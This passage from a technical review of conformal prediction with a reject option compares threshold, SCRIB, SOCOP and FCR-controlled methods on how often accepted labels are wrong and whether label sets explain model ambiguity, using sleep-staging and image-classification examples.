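Suppose two equally common inputs have true class probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.30, 0) for wake, N1 and REM. A shared threshold of 0.25 gives {wake} to the first and {wake, N1} to the second. The system therefore accepts "wake" for the first input, where it is wrong 40% of the time, and rejects the second, where "wake" would be wrong only 30% of the time. Swapping these decisions would lower the error rate among accepted labels from 40% to 30% and keep the rejection rate at one half.

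The threshold rule is still optimal for average set size. It returns 1.5 labels on average and has 80% coverage. Returning {wake, N1} for the first input instead of the second would keep the average at 1.5 but lower coverage to 75%, because adding N1 increases coverage less where its probability is 0.20 than where it is 0.30. Rejection depends on how often "wake" is wrong, and therefore on the probabilities of N1 and REM together, but a threshold rule checks each one separately.

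Separate thresholds work for this pair, for example 0.50 for wake, 0.35 for N1 and 0.15 for REM. The first input then gets {wake, REM} and the second gets {wake}. But if a third input with probabilities (0.70, 0, 0.30) should also get {wake}, the thresholds for N1 and REM must both be above 0.30. The first input, with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), then cannot get a second label. It gets {wake}, or an empty set if the wake threshold is above 0.60.

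The same happens when a shared threshold above 0.5 reproduces Chow's rule, because every rejected input then gets an empty set. A shared threshold below 0.5 can return several labels, but it no longer accepts and rejects the same inputs as Chow's rule.

Lin and colleagues state that equal thresholds give the best trade-off between accuracy and rejection when the scores are the true class probabilities. This is true only if the shared threshold is above 0.5 and empty sets count as rejections. They tested the trade-off on synthetic data with five classes, where the scores were the true probabilities. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 90.1 for SGR, which puts a single cut-off on the top score, and 89.9 for SCRIB. SCRIB's separate thresholds therefore made the trade-off only slightly worse on those data. A search over thresholds can come close to Chow's rule by raising them until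 rejected sets are empty, so this result is not evidence that thresholds that reject well also give informative sets.

Sadinle and colleagues' results on abalone, a kind of shellfish, show how large the conflict can be. They sorted 4,177 animals into young, middle-aged and old using measurements such as length and weight. At 90% coverage, a reject option that returned either one label or all three averaged 2.02 labels, so it must have rejected about 51% of the animals. LABEL, with a target of 90% coverage in each class, averaged 1.77 labels. Its sets did not mix young and old, so an ambiguous set had two labels, and about 77% of the animals must have received two. LABEL's output is more informative, but if two labels count as a rejection, it rejects about 50% more animals than the reject option.

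### Penalising only the rejection rate

Suppose a rule must reach a chosen coverage while minimizing only the share of sets with more than one label. Once a set has two labels, adding more doesn't change that share and can only raise coverage, so every rejection should list all the labels.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, proved this for conformal methods in an idealised setting where the true class probabilities are known. Their counterexample to thresholds uses the probabilities of input B, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, with a permitted miscoverage of 20%. A threshold rule always returns {wake, N1}, so it rejects every input, because the set has more than one label. A rule that rejects less often returns {wake} 40% of the time, chosen at random, and all three labels the other 60%. Its miscoverage is also 20%, because {wake} is wrong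 half the time. Its sets average 2.2 labels instead of 2, but it rejects only 60% of inputs.

When inputs differ, the best rule accepts those whose top label is most probable, as Chow's rule does, and returns every label for the rest. Vovk and colleagues object that a loss of this kind encourages "strategic behaviour", because the best rule ignores even large differences among the labels below the top one. They compare it to a badly designed score that rewards forecasters for reporting something other than their real probabilities, though they allow that such losses may still be useful. This problem does not arise with two classes, since any set with more than one label contains both.

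Penalising only the labels after the first gives a different result. The most probable label then adds no penalty, and each further label has to be probable enough to justify its own. In the idealised setting, the optimal sets include the top label and apply a threshold to the others, as Ha's rule does. Empty sets become optimal only when the permitted miscoverage exceeds the top label's error rate.

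SCRIB's usual objective constrains the contents of rejected sets even less. It limits errors among single-label sets but has no coverage target for other sets. Replacing {wake, N1} with {wake, REM}, or with all the sleep stages, would not change the rejection rate or the error rate among accepted labels. The labels in a rejected set are related to the input only because SCRIB builds its sets with thresholds.

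### SOCOP

The method of Wang and colleagues, which charges for both rejection and size, is called singleton-optimised conformal prediction, or SOCOP. Let λ be the charge for each label and η the price of coverage, meaning the value of each unit of probability that the set covers. The cost of a set S for one input is

cost(S) = (1 if S has more than one label) + λ × |S| − η × P(S).

The total cost is an average over inputs, so the method can find the best set for each input separately. For any given size, that set consists of the most probable labels. With λ at 0.2 and η at 4, the costs for the three sleep inputs are:

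| Input | {wake} | {wake, N1} | All three | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.80 | −2.44 | −2.40 | {wake, N1} |
| B | −1.80 | −1.80 | −2.40 | all three |
| C | −2.60 | −2.20 | −2.40 | {wake} |

As the price of coverage rises, labels enter the set and never leave it. At λ = 0.2, the sizes change at these prices:

| Input | One label | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 to 2.6 | 2.6 to 5.0 | above 5.0 |
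| B | 0.4 to 2.8 | never | above 2.8 |
| C | 0.3 to 4.7 | never | above 4.7 |

For A, going from one label to two adds 1.2 to the charges and 0.46 to the probability covered, so it becomes worthwhile when the weight on coverage reaches 1.2/0.46, or about 2.6. For B and C, the second and third labels enter together. Wang and colleagues find these weights by plotting the charges for each set size against the probability covered and stretching a line tightly under the points. The slopes of the line's segments are the weights at which the set grows.

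A label's conformal score is the price at which it enters the set. If A is a calibration example whose true stage is REM, its score is 5.0. Split conformal prediction then uses these scores to choose the price that gives the target coverage. Wang and colleagues use the cost only to design the score, and do not claim that the resulting sets have the lowest possible charges at that coverage.

With λ = 0, SOCOP returns either the top label or every label. As λ grows without limit, its sets approach those of a single probability threshold. Intermediate values can correct the earlier error of accepting the riskier input. For example, at λ = 0.2 and a price of 3.8, the input with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 gets all three labels, and the one with 0.70, 0.30 and 0 gets only {wake}. But SOCOP still doesn't always agree with Chow's rule. Between prices of 2.6 and 2.8, it rejects A and accepts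 B, although "wake" is equally likely to be wrong for both.

Wang and colleagues compared SOCOP with the two extremes at 95% coverage. They used two networks on ImageNet photographs, a network that sorts microscope images of kidney cells into eight types, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, on the four-option questions of a test called MMLU. The last column follows from the other two, since empty sets were extremely rare:

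| Test | Rule | Average set size | Sets with several labels | Labels per such set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152-v2 | threshold | 2.27 | 46.6% | 3.7 |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% | 5.0 |
| | top label or all | 249 | 24.9% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | threshold | 1.29 | 22.4% | 2.3 |
| | SOCOP | 1.36 | 17.5% | 3.0 |
| | top label or all | 136 | 13.5% | 1,000 |
| Kidney cells | threshold | 2.65 | 78.8% | 3.1 |
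| | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% | 3.9 |
| | top label or all | 4.93 | 56.2% | 8 |
| MMLU | threshold | 2.43 | 67.5% | 3.1 |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% | 3.5 |
| | top label or all | 2.63 | 54.4% | 4 |

Switching from the threshold rule to SOCOP increases the average set size only slightly, but the people who review the rejected cases see longer lists. With the first ImageNet network, the switch would remove 96 of every 1,000 images from review, but the remaining lists would contain 107 more labels in total. The switch saves work if opening a case takes more effort than reading roughly one extra label. On MMLU, the average list grew from about three of the four options to 3.5, so the lists excluded very little.

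The value of λ sets how much weight each kind of work gets. For these tests, Wang and colleagues plotted the two measures for many values of λ on separate tuning data and chose a point at the bend of the curve, beyond which improving one measure worsens the other much more. The extra penalty can also start at a different set size. If two employees can each check one label, a laboratory might apply it only from the third label on.

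### SCRIB's reply

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that when the goal includes the rejection rate, the best form of rule depends on how the predictions are distributed. But they argue that thresholds are intuitive, have few parameters to overfit, and work well because the rejection rate and average set size usually rise and fall together. To test whether the two move together, they drew 1,000 random threshold combinations for each of the four medical datasets and measured both quantities on test data, repeating this over 20 random splits. The correlations were between 0.8 and 0.9 on all four.

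A correlation between the two measures across random thresholds is weak evidence for this purpose. Many random combinations are too low for most classes and give large sets for almost every input, while others are high and give few labels, and both measures reflect that difference. The relevant comparison is between good rules that meet the same target, where the two measures can move in opposite directions. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests at fixed coverage, raising λ reduced average set size but increased the share of sets with several labels.

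Lin and colleagues' results include such a case. On the ECGs, the version of SCRIB with one threshold rejected 57% of recordings and returned 2.70 labels on average, while LABEL rejected 66% but returned only 1.67 labels. Someone might prefer SCRIB for its fewer rejections or LABEL for its shorter lists. The two had different error targets, so the comparison does not show which is better overall, but it does show that rejection rate and average number of labels can rank methods differently.

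The other two arguments for thresholds are stronger. A rule with one number per class is easy to inspect, and a more flexible rule could overfit the few calibration examples of a rare class. But a system can use different thresholds to decide whether to reject and to choose which labels to show. For example, it could accept "wake" whenever its probability is at least 0.65 and otherwise list every stage with a probability of at least 0.15. It would accept the input with probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, and reject the one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, showing all three stages. The first cut-off follows Chow's rule, and the second keeps the lists short for their coverage.

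## How often the accepted single labels are wrong

Users of any acceptance rule need to know how often the accepted labels are wrong, and coverage doesn't give them that rate. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), for example, describes a system that refers doubtful images to experts. It accepts the model's label whenever the conformal set contains only one, and treats the model as "sufficiently confident" in those cases. If the sets have 95% coverage, usually fewer than 95% of the accepted labels are right.

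Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 stretches of a recording into "awake" and "asleep" with 95% coverage, so 50 of its label sets miss the true label. It returns one label for 600 stretches and both labels for 400. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 50 errors fall among the 600 single labels, and 8.3% of the accepted labels are wrong.

### The formula for two classes

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the general formula. With two classes, a set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is. Miscoverage is therefore the share of empty sets plus the share of sets with a wrong single label. Rearranging gives

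accepted-label error = (miscoverage − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

The same 95% coverage is compatible with very different errors:

| Both labels | One label | No label | Accepted-label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 90% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 25% |

In the benchmark on predicting early birth, 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes. If coverage was exactly the intended 90% and no set was empty, about 37% of the single labels were wrong.

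The formula doesn't require labels for the new inputs, because it uses only the counts of empty and single-label sets. If a batch of 1,000 inputs at 5% miscoverage (50 expected errors) has 10 empty sets and 600 single labels, the estimated error rate among the single labels is (50 − 10)/600, or 6.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found this estimate noisy at high miscoverage levels, probably because many sets were empty and few labels were accepted.

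Estimating the error for each true class is harder because it requires counting, for example, how many truly awake stretches received an empty set, and the true labels are unknown. Groups defined by visible features, such as age or sex, avoid this problem. If the conformal method uses a separate threshold for each group, the same formula gives the error within each group.

### Miscoverage for one set of calibration data

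The formula requires the actual miscoverage, which can differ from the level the user chose. The two are equal in online conformal prediction, where the program receives the true label after each prediction and adds it to its examples. In split conformal prediction, the actual miscoverage varies with the calibration set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that Linusson and co-authors (2016) and Bortolussi and co-authors (2019) overlooked this difference, so their formulas are approximately right only for large calibration sets.

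Dividing by the share of single labels magnifies the difference between the requested and actual miscoverage. Suppose a user asks for 10% miscoverage, but an unlucky sample of 99 calibration examples gives 13%. If 60% of the label sets have one label and none are empty, the accepted-label error is 22% instead of the expected 17%.

The correction is to run the method at a stricter level. To keep miscoverage at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n calibration examples, it is enough to use the level

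α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For α = 5%, δ = 5% and 5,000 calibration examples, α′ is 3.3%. With 500 examples, the deduction from α is 5.5 points, which is more than α itself, so no usable level remains. The printed bound on the accepted-label error mistakenly has α′ in the numerator, where the argument supports only α. Since α′ is roughly the average miscoverage at the stricter setting, the actual miscoverage would exceed it for about half of all calibration sets.

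Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, avoids most of this waste by using the exact distribution of miscoverage across calibration sets. With 500 examples, this allows a level of 3.4% for the same 5% limit. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that coverage varies widely when calibration data are scarce, and proposes a similar adjustment for methods that predict a range of numbers.

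A hospital with more labelled data can measure the accepted-label error directly. Zwart recommends fixing the thresholds first and then sorting a separate set of labelled examples, the audit data, by true class and by the set they receive. For the awake–asleep classifier, the result might be:

| Set | Truly awake | Truly asleep |
|---|---|---|
| {awake} | 290 | 20 |
| {asleep} | 30 | 260 |
| both | 180 | 220 |
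| none | 0 | 0 |

Fifty of the 600 accepted labels (8.3%) are wrong. Because the rule was fixed in advance, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 600 tosses of a biased coin. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 6.2% to 10.8%. This interval is valid only for a rule and an error rate chosen before the audit. If the hospital audits several rules and keeps the one that looks best, it needs another audit to get a valid interval for that rule.

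### Rejection rates that no setting can reach

Users may want to choose the rejection rate themselves. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues plot the error rate among accepted labels against the rejection rate as the permitted miscoverage varies. In one test, they predicted whether chemicals biodegrade by comparing each new chemical with its nearest neighbour in each class. At every miscoverage level, at most about 40% of the sets had one label, so the rejection rate could not fall below about 60%.

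This happens because labels leave the set one at a time as the permitted miscoverage rises. Suppose one input loses its two labels at 2% and 8%, and a second loses its two labels at 10% and 30%. At a level of 5%, the classifier accepts the first input and returns both labels for the second. At 20%, it returns an empty set for the first and accepts the second. The classifier can't accept both inputs at any single level. Chow's rule, by contrast, can accept every input if the cut-off on the top score is low enough.

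The same rejection rate can also occur at two levels, one where most rejected inputs have both labels and one where many have none. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise choosing the lower level, which gives the lower error. In another test, on spam emails, achieving very low errors could require rejecting a very large share of the emails.

### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, a set with several labels can also miss the true one, so some of the errors occur on rejected inputs. The two-class formula then gives only an upper bound on the error rate among accepted labels.

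If inputs A, B and C are equally common and their scores are accurate, their sets at a shared threshold of 0.25 miss the true stage 18% of the time on average. Only C gets a single label, so the bound on the error rate of accepted labels is 18% divided by one third, or 54%. The actual rate is 30%, since "wake" is wrong for C 30% of the time.

The bound depends on the rejection rate, so it differs between rules. In Wang and colleagues' tests on kidney cells at 95% coverage, it is about 24% for the threshold rule, 14% for SOCOP and 11% for the rule that returns either the top label or every label. Only the last figure is the actual error, because a list of every label always includes the correct one. The other two rules' actual errors may be lower than their bounds, so these figures do not show which rule's accepted labels are most reliable.

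When there are several classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest using a separate two-class model for each, such as "N1 or not". The formula then applies to each model separately, but two models may assign different classes to the same stretch, and the formula does not cover the rule used to choose between them.

### SCRIB's bound for each class

SCRIB limits the accepted-label error within each true class directly instead of inferring it from coverage. Lin and colleagues support this with a theorem about a fixed set classifier. Let r be its true error among accepted inputs of one class, and let n be the number of examples of that class that receive a single label. The measured error equals r on average, and the probability that it is too high by at least ε satisfies

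P(measured error ≥ r + ε) ≤ exp(−n × D(r + ε, r)),

where D measures how far apart two error rates are. For rates a and b, D(a, b) is a × ln(a/b) plus (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows.

This inequality covers the harmless case, in which the classifier looks worse than it is. A hospital is more worried about a measured error that is too low. The same argument covers that case if r − ε replaces r + ε. Suppose the true error is 15%. The probability of measuring 10% or less is then at most:

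| Accepted examples of the class | Bound |
|---|---|
| 17 | 83% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 500 | 0.4% |

Each half of the held-out X-rays had only about 17 COVID-19 cases. Even if SCRIB accepted all of them, the bound would be nearly useless. The bound is also loose, since the exact probability for 17 examples is about 25%. But even an exact calculation would need at least 29 accepted cases, with no mistakes, to show at 95% confidence that the error is below 10%.

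The theorem also does not apply to the calibration data that SCRIB used to choose its thresholds. The search looks for the lowest rejection rate among rules that seem to meet the limits, which favours rules whose measured errors are low by chance. Suppose 20 rules each have a true error of 15%, and each is tested on its own 100 examples. Each rule has about a 10% chance of showing an error of 10% or less, but the chance that at least one does is about 88%. SCRIB compares far more than 20 rules, but it tests them on the same examples, so their measured errors are correlated and the effect is weaker than this calculation suggests.

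Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, where they recommend choosing the thresholds on one set of labelled data and computing the bound on another, as in Zwart's audit. They add that the original estimate is usually very close when there is plenty of data. That is plausible for wakefulness, which has tens of thousands of examples, but not for COVID-19.

### Controlling errors among the reported sets

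A laboratory may also report some sets with several labels, such as any set with at most two stages or any set that rules out wakefulness, and send the other stretches to a technician. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, let the user define which sets are informative, provided that removing labels from an informative set leaves it informative. They then limit the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label, counted as zero if nothing is reported. If only single-label sets are informative, this rate is the expected accepted-label error in a batch of inputs.

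Reporting only the informative sets from an ordinary conformal method raises this rate, for the same reason that single labels are wrong more often than sets in general. Gazin and colleagues tested this on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs. The ordinary method's rate was about 15%, above the limit of 10%.

Their first remedy, InfoSP, makes the sets more cautious until the errors fit. It is equivalent to the following steps:

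1. Build a conformal set for every new input at the chosen level, say 10% miscoverage, and keep the informative ones.
2. Multiply 10% by the share of inputs kept, and rebuild those sets at the new, stricter level.
3. Drop any set that is no longer informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more sets drop out.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 inputs have informative sets at a miscoverage level of 10%. Lowering the level to 8% leaves 600 informative sets, and all 600 remain informative at 6%. At 6%, about 60 of the 1,000 sets would miss the true label. Even if all 60 are among the 600 reported sets, only about 10% of the reported sets are wrong.

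This arithmetic doesn't prove the limit holds, because the same calibration data determine both the sets and the selection. But Gazin and colleagues proved that InfoSP keeps the false coverage rate within the limit for any number of examples, if the calibration examples and new inputs are independent draws from one population. In another version, they compare each candidate label only with calibration examples of that class. The guarantee then holds even if the new batch has a different mix of classes, as long as the inputs within each class are of the same kind as before. This guarantee still covers all reported sets together and does not limit the error within N1.

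InfoSP can be stricter than necessary when few inputs have informative sets. If only 5% of stretches can be distinguished from wakefulness, the level falls from 10% to at most 0.5%, even though many of the misses would have been on stretches that nobody reports. To address this, InfoSCOP splits the calibration data. It uses one part to select the new inputs and remaining calibration examples that are likely to have informative sets, then runs InfoSP on those. A larger share of these inputs have informative sets, so the level doesn't have to fall as far.

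On the photographs, InfoSP and InfoSCOP both kept the error within 10% but reported fewer sets than the uncorrected method. InfoSCOP reported more useful sets than InfoSP when a set had to exclude birds to count as informative. The two performed about equally when every set except the full list of labels counted as informative.

### Choosing the set and the selection together

InfoSP and InfoSCOP start from standard conformal sets and adjust their level. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, instead ask which sets would be best to report if the true class probabilities were known. In their experiments, a correct set of s labels earns 1/s, and the aim is to earn as much as possible while keeping the false coverage rate at or below α. The best rule gives each informative set S the value

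P(S)/|S| + μ × (P(S) − (1 − α)),

where μ determines how heavily the rule penalises a set whose probability falls short of 1 − α. For each input, the rule finds the set with the highest value and reports it only if the value is positive.

Suppose α is 10% and sets of one or two labels are informative. The reports for the three sleep inputs change as μ rises:

| Input | Report {wake} | Report {wake, N1} | Report nothing |
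|---|---|---|---|
| A | μ below 0.04 | μ above 0.04 | never |
| B | μ below 0.33 | μ from 0.33 to 4 | μ above 4 |
| C | μ below 1.25 | μ above 1.25 | never |

If the three inputs are equally common, the average error of the reported sets is 18% at μ = 1 and about 11% at μ = 2. When μ is above 4, the rule rejects B and reports {wake, N1} for A and C, with an average error of 7%.

In practice, the method, called OGInfoSP, uses the base classifier's scores as the probabilities. It raises μ from zero until the estimated error is within the limit. This estimate is the share of calibration examples that would receive a wrong report, divided by the share of new inputs that would receive any report. The method adds one to the count of calibration errors, as the proof requires.

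If only single labels are informative, the method becomes a cut-off on the top score, as in Chow's rule. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, 59 of 999 calibration examples have a wrong label scoring above it, and 300 of 500 new inputs have a top score above it. The estimated error is (59 + 1)/1,000 divided by 300/500, or 10%. The method uses the lowest cut-off that keeps the estimated error within the limit. This directly controls the average error of accepted labels for any number of classes.

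Solomon and colleagues proved that OGInfoSP keeps the false coverage rate within the limit even if the scores are poor. The proof requires that an input's best set never lose a label as μ rises. This requirement holds when the definition of an informative set depends on the set's size or on which classes it excludes, but it can fail for more complicated definitions.

Poor scores can still make the method useless. In a test on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, only single animal labels counted as informative. The method's reward was almost zero until the network's probabilities were corrected, after which it was high, and much higher than that of InfoSP or InfoSCOP at the same 10% limit. Reporting the network's top label whenever it was an animal gave an error far above the limit. When there were only three classes and every set except the full list counted as informative, all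 the methods with a guarantee performed similarly.

### What each guarantee averages over

The guarantees limit different averages:

| Method | Error it limits | Inputs in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | sets that miss the true label | all inputs |
| LABEL | sets that miss the true label | all inputs of one true class |
| SCRIB, checked on fresh data | wrong single labels | accepted inputs of one true class |
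| InfoSP, InfoSCOP, OGInfoSP | reported sets that miss the true label | reported inputs in a batch |

A limit on the error rate within each true class can still leave most labels of a rare class wrong. Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 true wake stretches and 50 true N1 stretches, and mislabels 10% of each as the other stage. It then labels 145 stretches "N1", of which 45 are N1 and 100 are wake. The classifier would meet SCRIB's limit, but 69% of its "N1" labels would be wrong, so they would usually mislead a technician.

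The false coverage rate has a different weakness in small batches, because a batch with no reports counts as having no errors. If a system receives inputs one at a time, reports on 20% of them and is wrong in half of those reports, its false coverage rate is only 10%. This affects OGInfoSP-Cal, a version of the method for inputs that need an immediate decision. Its finite-sample guarantee limits the probability that the next input receives a wrong report, not the probability that a report is wrong. Solomon and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, the error rate among reports can exceed the same limit only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the training and calibration data grow. In their experiments, the two versions performed almost identically.

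Like coverage, these are all averages, so none gives the error for an individual input. A technician who sees only the accepted labels cannot tell which are more likely to be wrong.

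## Whether the set explains the model's ambiguity

When SCRIB rejects an input, the person who takes over gets a list of labels. Lin and colleagues argue that this list explains the rejection, whereas an ordinary reject option gives no reason. They say the list shows "what competing predictions are causing the rejection given our risk targets", and that it helps experts understand how the model behaves by explaining the "underlying ambiguity".

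An explanation could show a technician which sleep stages are candidates, why they are candidates, or whether the uncertainty comes from the recording or the network. A label set shows only which stages are candidates. The set {wake, N1} shows that both labels passed their cut-offs, but not which brain waves led to N1's inclusion or whether a better network would have excluded it.

### Label sets and full lists of scores

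SCRIB gives different sets to inputs A and B, although they have the same top score. The set for A is {wake, N1}, so the technician can concentrate on those two stages. For B, the technician must also consider REM.

The full list of scores shows more than the set does, for example that wake and N1 are almost tied in A. Anyone who has the scores and the thresholds can work out the set. But the set is easier to read when there are 1,000 classes, and thresholds chosen on calibration data can partly make up for scores that are too high or too low. A display can combine the scores and the set, as the sleep-staging tool from 2021 does.

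Lin and colleagues suggest also giving experts the estimated miscoverage of each class. This figure is easy to misread because it includes the stretches with a single label, which the technician never sees. Suppose 50 of 100 true N1 stretches get a single label, which is wrong for 5, and the other 50 get several labels, which omit N1 for 15. Miscoverage is 20% overall but 30% among the rejected stretches. Both figures are averages over many stretches and do not describe the one on the screen.

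### How thresholds change the message

If a stricter limit on N1 errors lowers the N1 threshold from 0.25 to 0.20, the output for C changes from an accepted "wake" to {wake, N1}, even though the recording and the network stay the same.

This effect can be large. On ISRUC, SCRIB's rejection rate was 30% with one shared threshold and 71% with a separate threshold for each stage. At least 41% of the stretches therefore got several labels only when each stage had its own threshold.

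A set includes N1 when the model's N1 score passes the N1 threshold. That threshold may be low because other N1 stretches in the calibration data looked like wakefulness, so a technician who takes every listed N1 as a sign that this recording resembles N1 would often be misled. SCRIB's search also starts from random thresholds, so two runs on the same data could end with different thresholds and give the same stretch different sets.

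The set is an exact account of the rejection rule because it lists the labels that reached their thresholds. It explains much less about the network, and the phrase "given our risk targets" is essential to the claim.

### The neurologist's ratings

Lin and colleagues asked one neurologist who specialises in sleep medicine to rate SCRIB's sets for 50 stretches from ISRUC on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. A set lost points if it missed a likely stage or was needlessly ambiguous, for example by always listing every stage. The neurologist also rated sets produced with one threshold shared by all stages, which the researchers chose so that both methods returned the same number of single labels. SCRIB's sets averaged 3.86 (standard deviation 0.86) and the shared-threshold sets averaged 3.42 (standard deviation 0.91), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

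For each of the five stages, the researchers picked ten stretches, made up of the one on which the network was most certain, three with high entropy (at the 80th, 90th and 100th percentiles), and six chosen at random. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its scores. This selection gave difficult stretches extra weight, and N1 made up a fifth of the sample, compared with about 13% of the held-out data. The sample is useful for studying uncertainty, but its average ratings do not describe a typical night.

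The ratings measure how sensible the sets looked to a specialist, not how well they explain the network. If a network wrongly gave similar scores to wake and deep sleep, a set containing those two stages would accurately show the network's ambiguity but still deserve a low rating. The sample almost certainly included single-label sets, so part of SCRIB's advantage may come from better single labels.

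The study had only one rater, so it cannot show whether other neurologists would agree, and the p-value does not measure such agreement. The researchers did not test whether the neurologist understood why a label was listed or made better decisions with the sets. They also did not compare the sets with a plain rejection, so the study does not show that a list of labels is more useful than no list.

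### Comparison with human disagreement

If sets reflect ambiguity in the input, they should be larger where people disagree. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, examined this with CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 50 people. They treated each label's share of the votes as its probability and compared sets of a fixed size with sets from a single threshold, which can vary in size. At the same average size, the varying sets missed the true label less often.

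One of their examples shows why. Suppose a third of inputs have one possible label, a third have two and a third have three, with the possible labels for each input equally probable. Lists of exactly two labels omit the true label for a third of the inputs with three possible labels, which is 11% of all inputs. Lists of all the possible labels for each input also average two labels, but they always include the true one.

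The CIFAR-10H error rates come from the votes, not from a trained classifier. They show that people's doubt varies between photographs in a way that label sets could express, but not that a classifier's sets match that doubt.

A classifier can learn such ambiguity if its training labels contain it. In another experiment, Lorieul and colleagues divided the ten digits into groups and replaced each handwritten digit's label with a random label from its group. Networks trained on these labels learned the groups well. When the groups differed in size, lists that averaged three labels had an error rate of zero, compared with about 10% for lists of exactly three.

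Ordinary training labels may contain much less of this information. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested eight image networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a collection of faces labelled for emotion by up to ten people each. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, all eight networks agreed on a label but the annotators did not. That figure overstates the problem, because one dissenting vote out of about 50 counts as disagreement. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of these 5,044 photographs. The figure is also weak evidence about label sets, since eight networks could all rank wake first for input A and still return {wake, N1}.

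The networks' scores are a better guide to what their sets would contain. Singh and Pakrashi compared how evenly each network spread its scores with how evenly people spread their votes. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the images in the same order, was about 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and about 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+.

On 84% of the CIFAR-10H photographs, the top score averaged over the eight networks was above 0.95. If a network gives one label more than 0.95, the other nine share less than 0.05, so a threshold rule with cut-offs of at least 0.05 cannot list any of them. Yet these photographs accounted for nearly two thirds of the annotators' total disagreement, measured by the entropy of their votes.

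Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training with one label per image, which they say gives networks no signal about disagreement. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the experiment with digits also used one label per image. There, the networks could learn from labels that varied between similar images.

The weak match with human disagreement counts against reading the sets as an explanation of ambiguity in the input. It is less of a problem for the claim about the model's behaviour, because a network can be certain and correct where people are not. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) approaches human disagreement in content moderation differently, by computing a conformal score for each annotator's label. The scores show whose labels fit a model's predictions worst, but the paper does not use them to build label sets.

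### Doubt in the input or in the model

The network might return all three stages for input B because the recording fits several of them, or because the training data included too few similar recordings. A technician may be unable to settle the stage in the first case even after a closer look, but might recognise it at once in the second.

Hagos and Lundström (2026), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, point out that there is no clear evidence of whether, or how well, the size of a conformal set reflects ambiguity in the data, although researchers often assume that it does.

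The calibration data can also make a set larger. Suppose a laboratory calibrates on recordings from healthy volunteers and from patients whose sleep is harder to classify. A single cut-off for everyone will be lower than the volunteers alone would need, so some volunteers get extra labels. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for numerical predictions, where the output is a range instead of a set of labels. As RC Trust's *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger* explains, the method shows how much of the uncertainty comes from calibration data that mixes unlike cases.

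### Methods that add reasons

A classifier can return the same label set for different reasons. Lorieul and colleagues note that photographs in CIFAR-10 are ambiguous because of their low resolution, while many in ImageNet contain several objects. A classifier could therefore return {banana, orange} for a blurred photograph of one fruit or a clear photograph of both.

One way to explain an output is to find a small change to the input that would change it. In *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) explained rejections this way for classifiers that compare each input with typical examples. They wrote that nobody had considered explaining rejections before. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends the idea to any reject option. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Conformal Prediction Sets*, Maalej,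 Sönströd and Johansson (2025) look for the smallest changes to an input that alter its label set. For a sleep recording, such an explanation might be that N1 would leave the set if one type of brain wave were slightly stronger.

*Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej, 2025) instead explains each label's p-value, which is low when the label fits the input worse than most calibration examples fit their true labels. For C, the conformal score of N1 is 0.80. If 14 of the 99 calibration scores are at least that high, N1's p-value is (14 + 1)/100 = 0.15, which exceeds the permitted miscoverage of 0.10, so N1 is in the set. The paper uses SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input's features, to show how much each feature raised or lowered the p-value. Each label gets its own explanation, including labels that narrowly missed the set.

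Other methods look at different causes. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes ConformaSight, which focuses on how calibration affects the sets. In *Neuron Explanations for Conformal Prediction (Student Abstract)*, Lidder, Morse and colleagues propose tracing the uncertainty to individual neurons.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds the reasons into the classifier. In the main tests, the network describes each class by 5 features from a shared pool of 50. For a new image, it ranks the features of the most probable class by how strongly they appear. It can return every class that has the same strongest features in the same order, and calibration determines how many features the classes must share. In one photograph, two features indicate a black bird, but the red eye that distinguishes a bronzed cowbird from a shiny cowbird is hard to see. The method returns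 several black bird species, and the missing eye feature explains why the set is not smaller.

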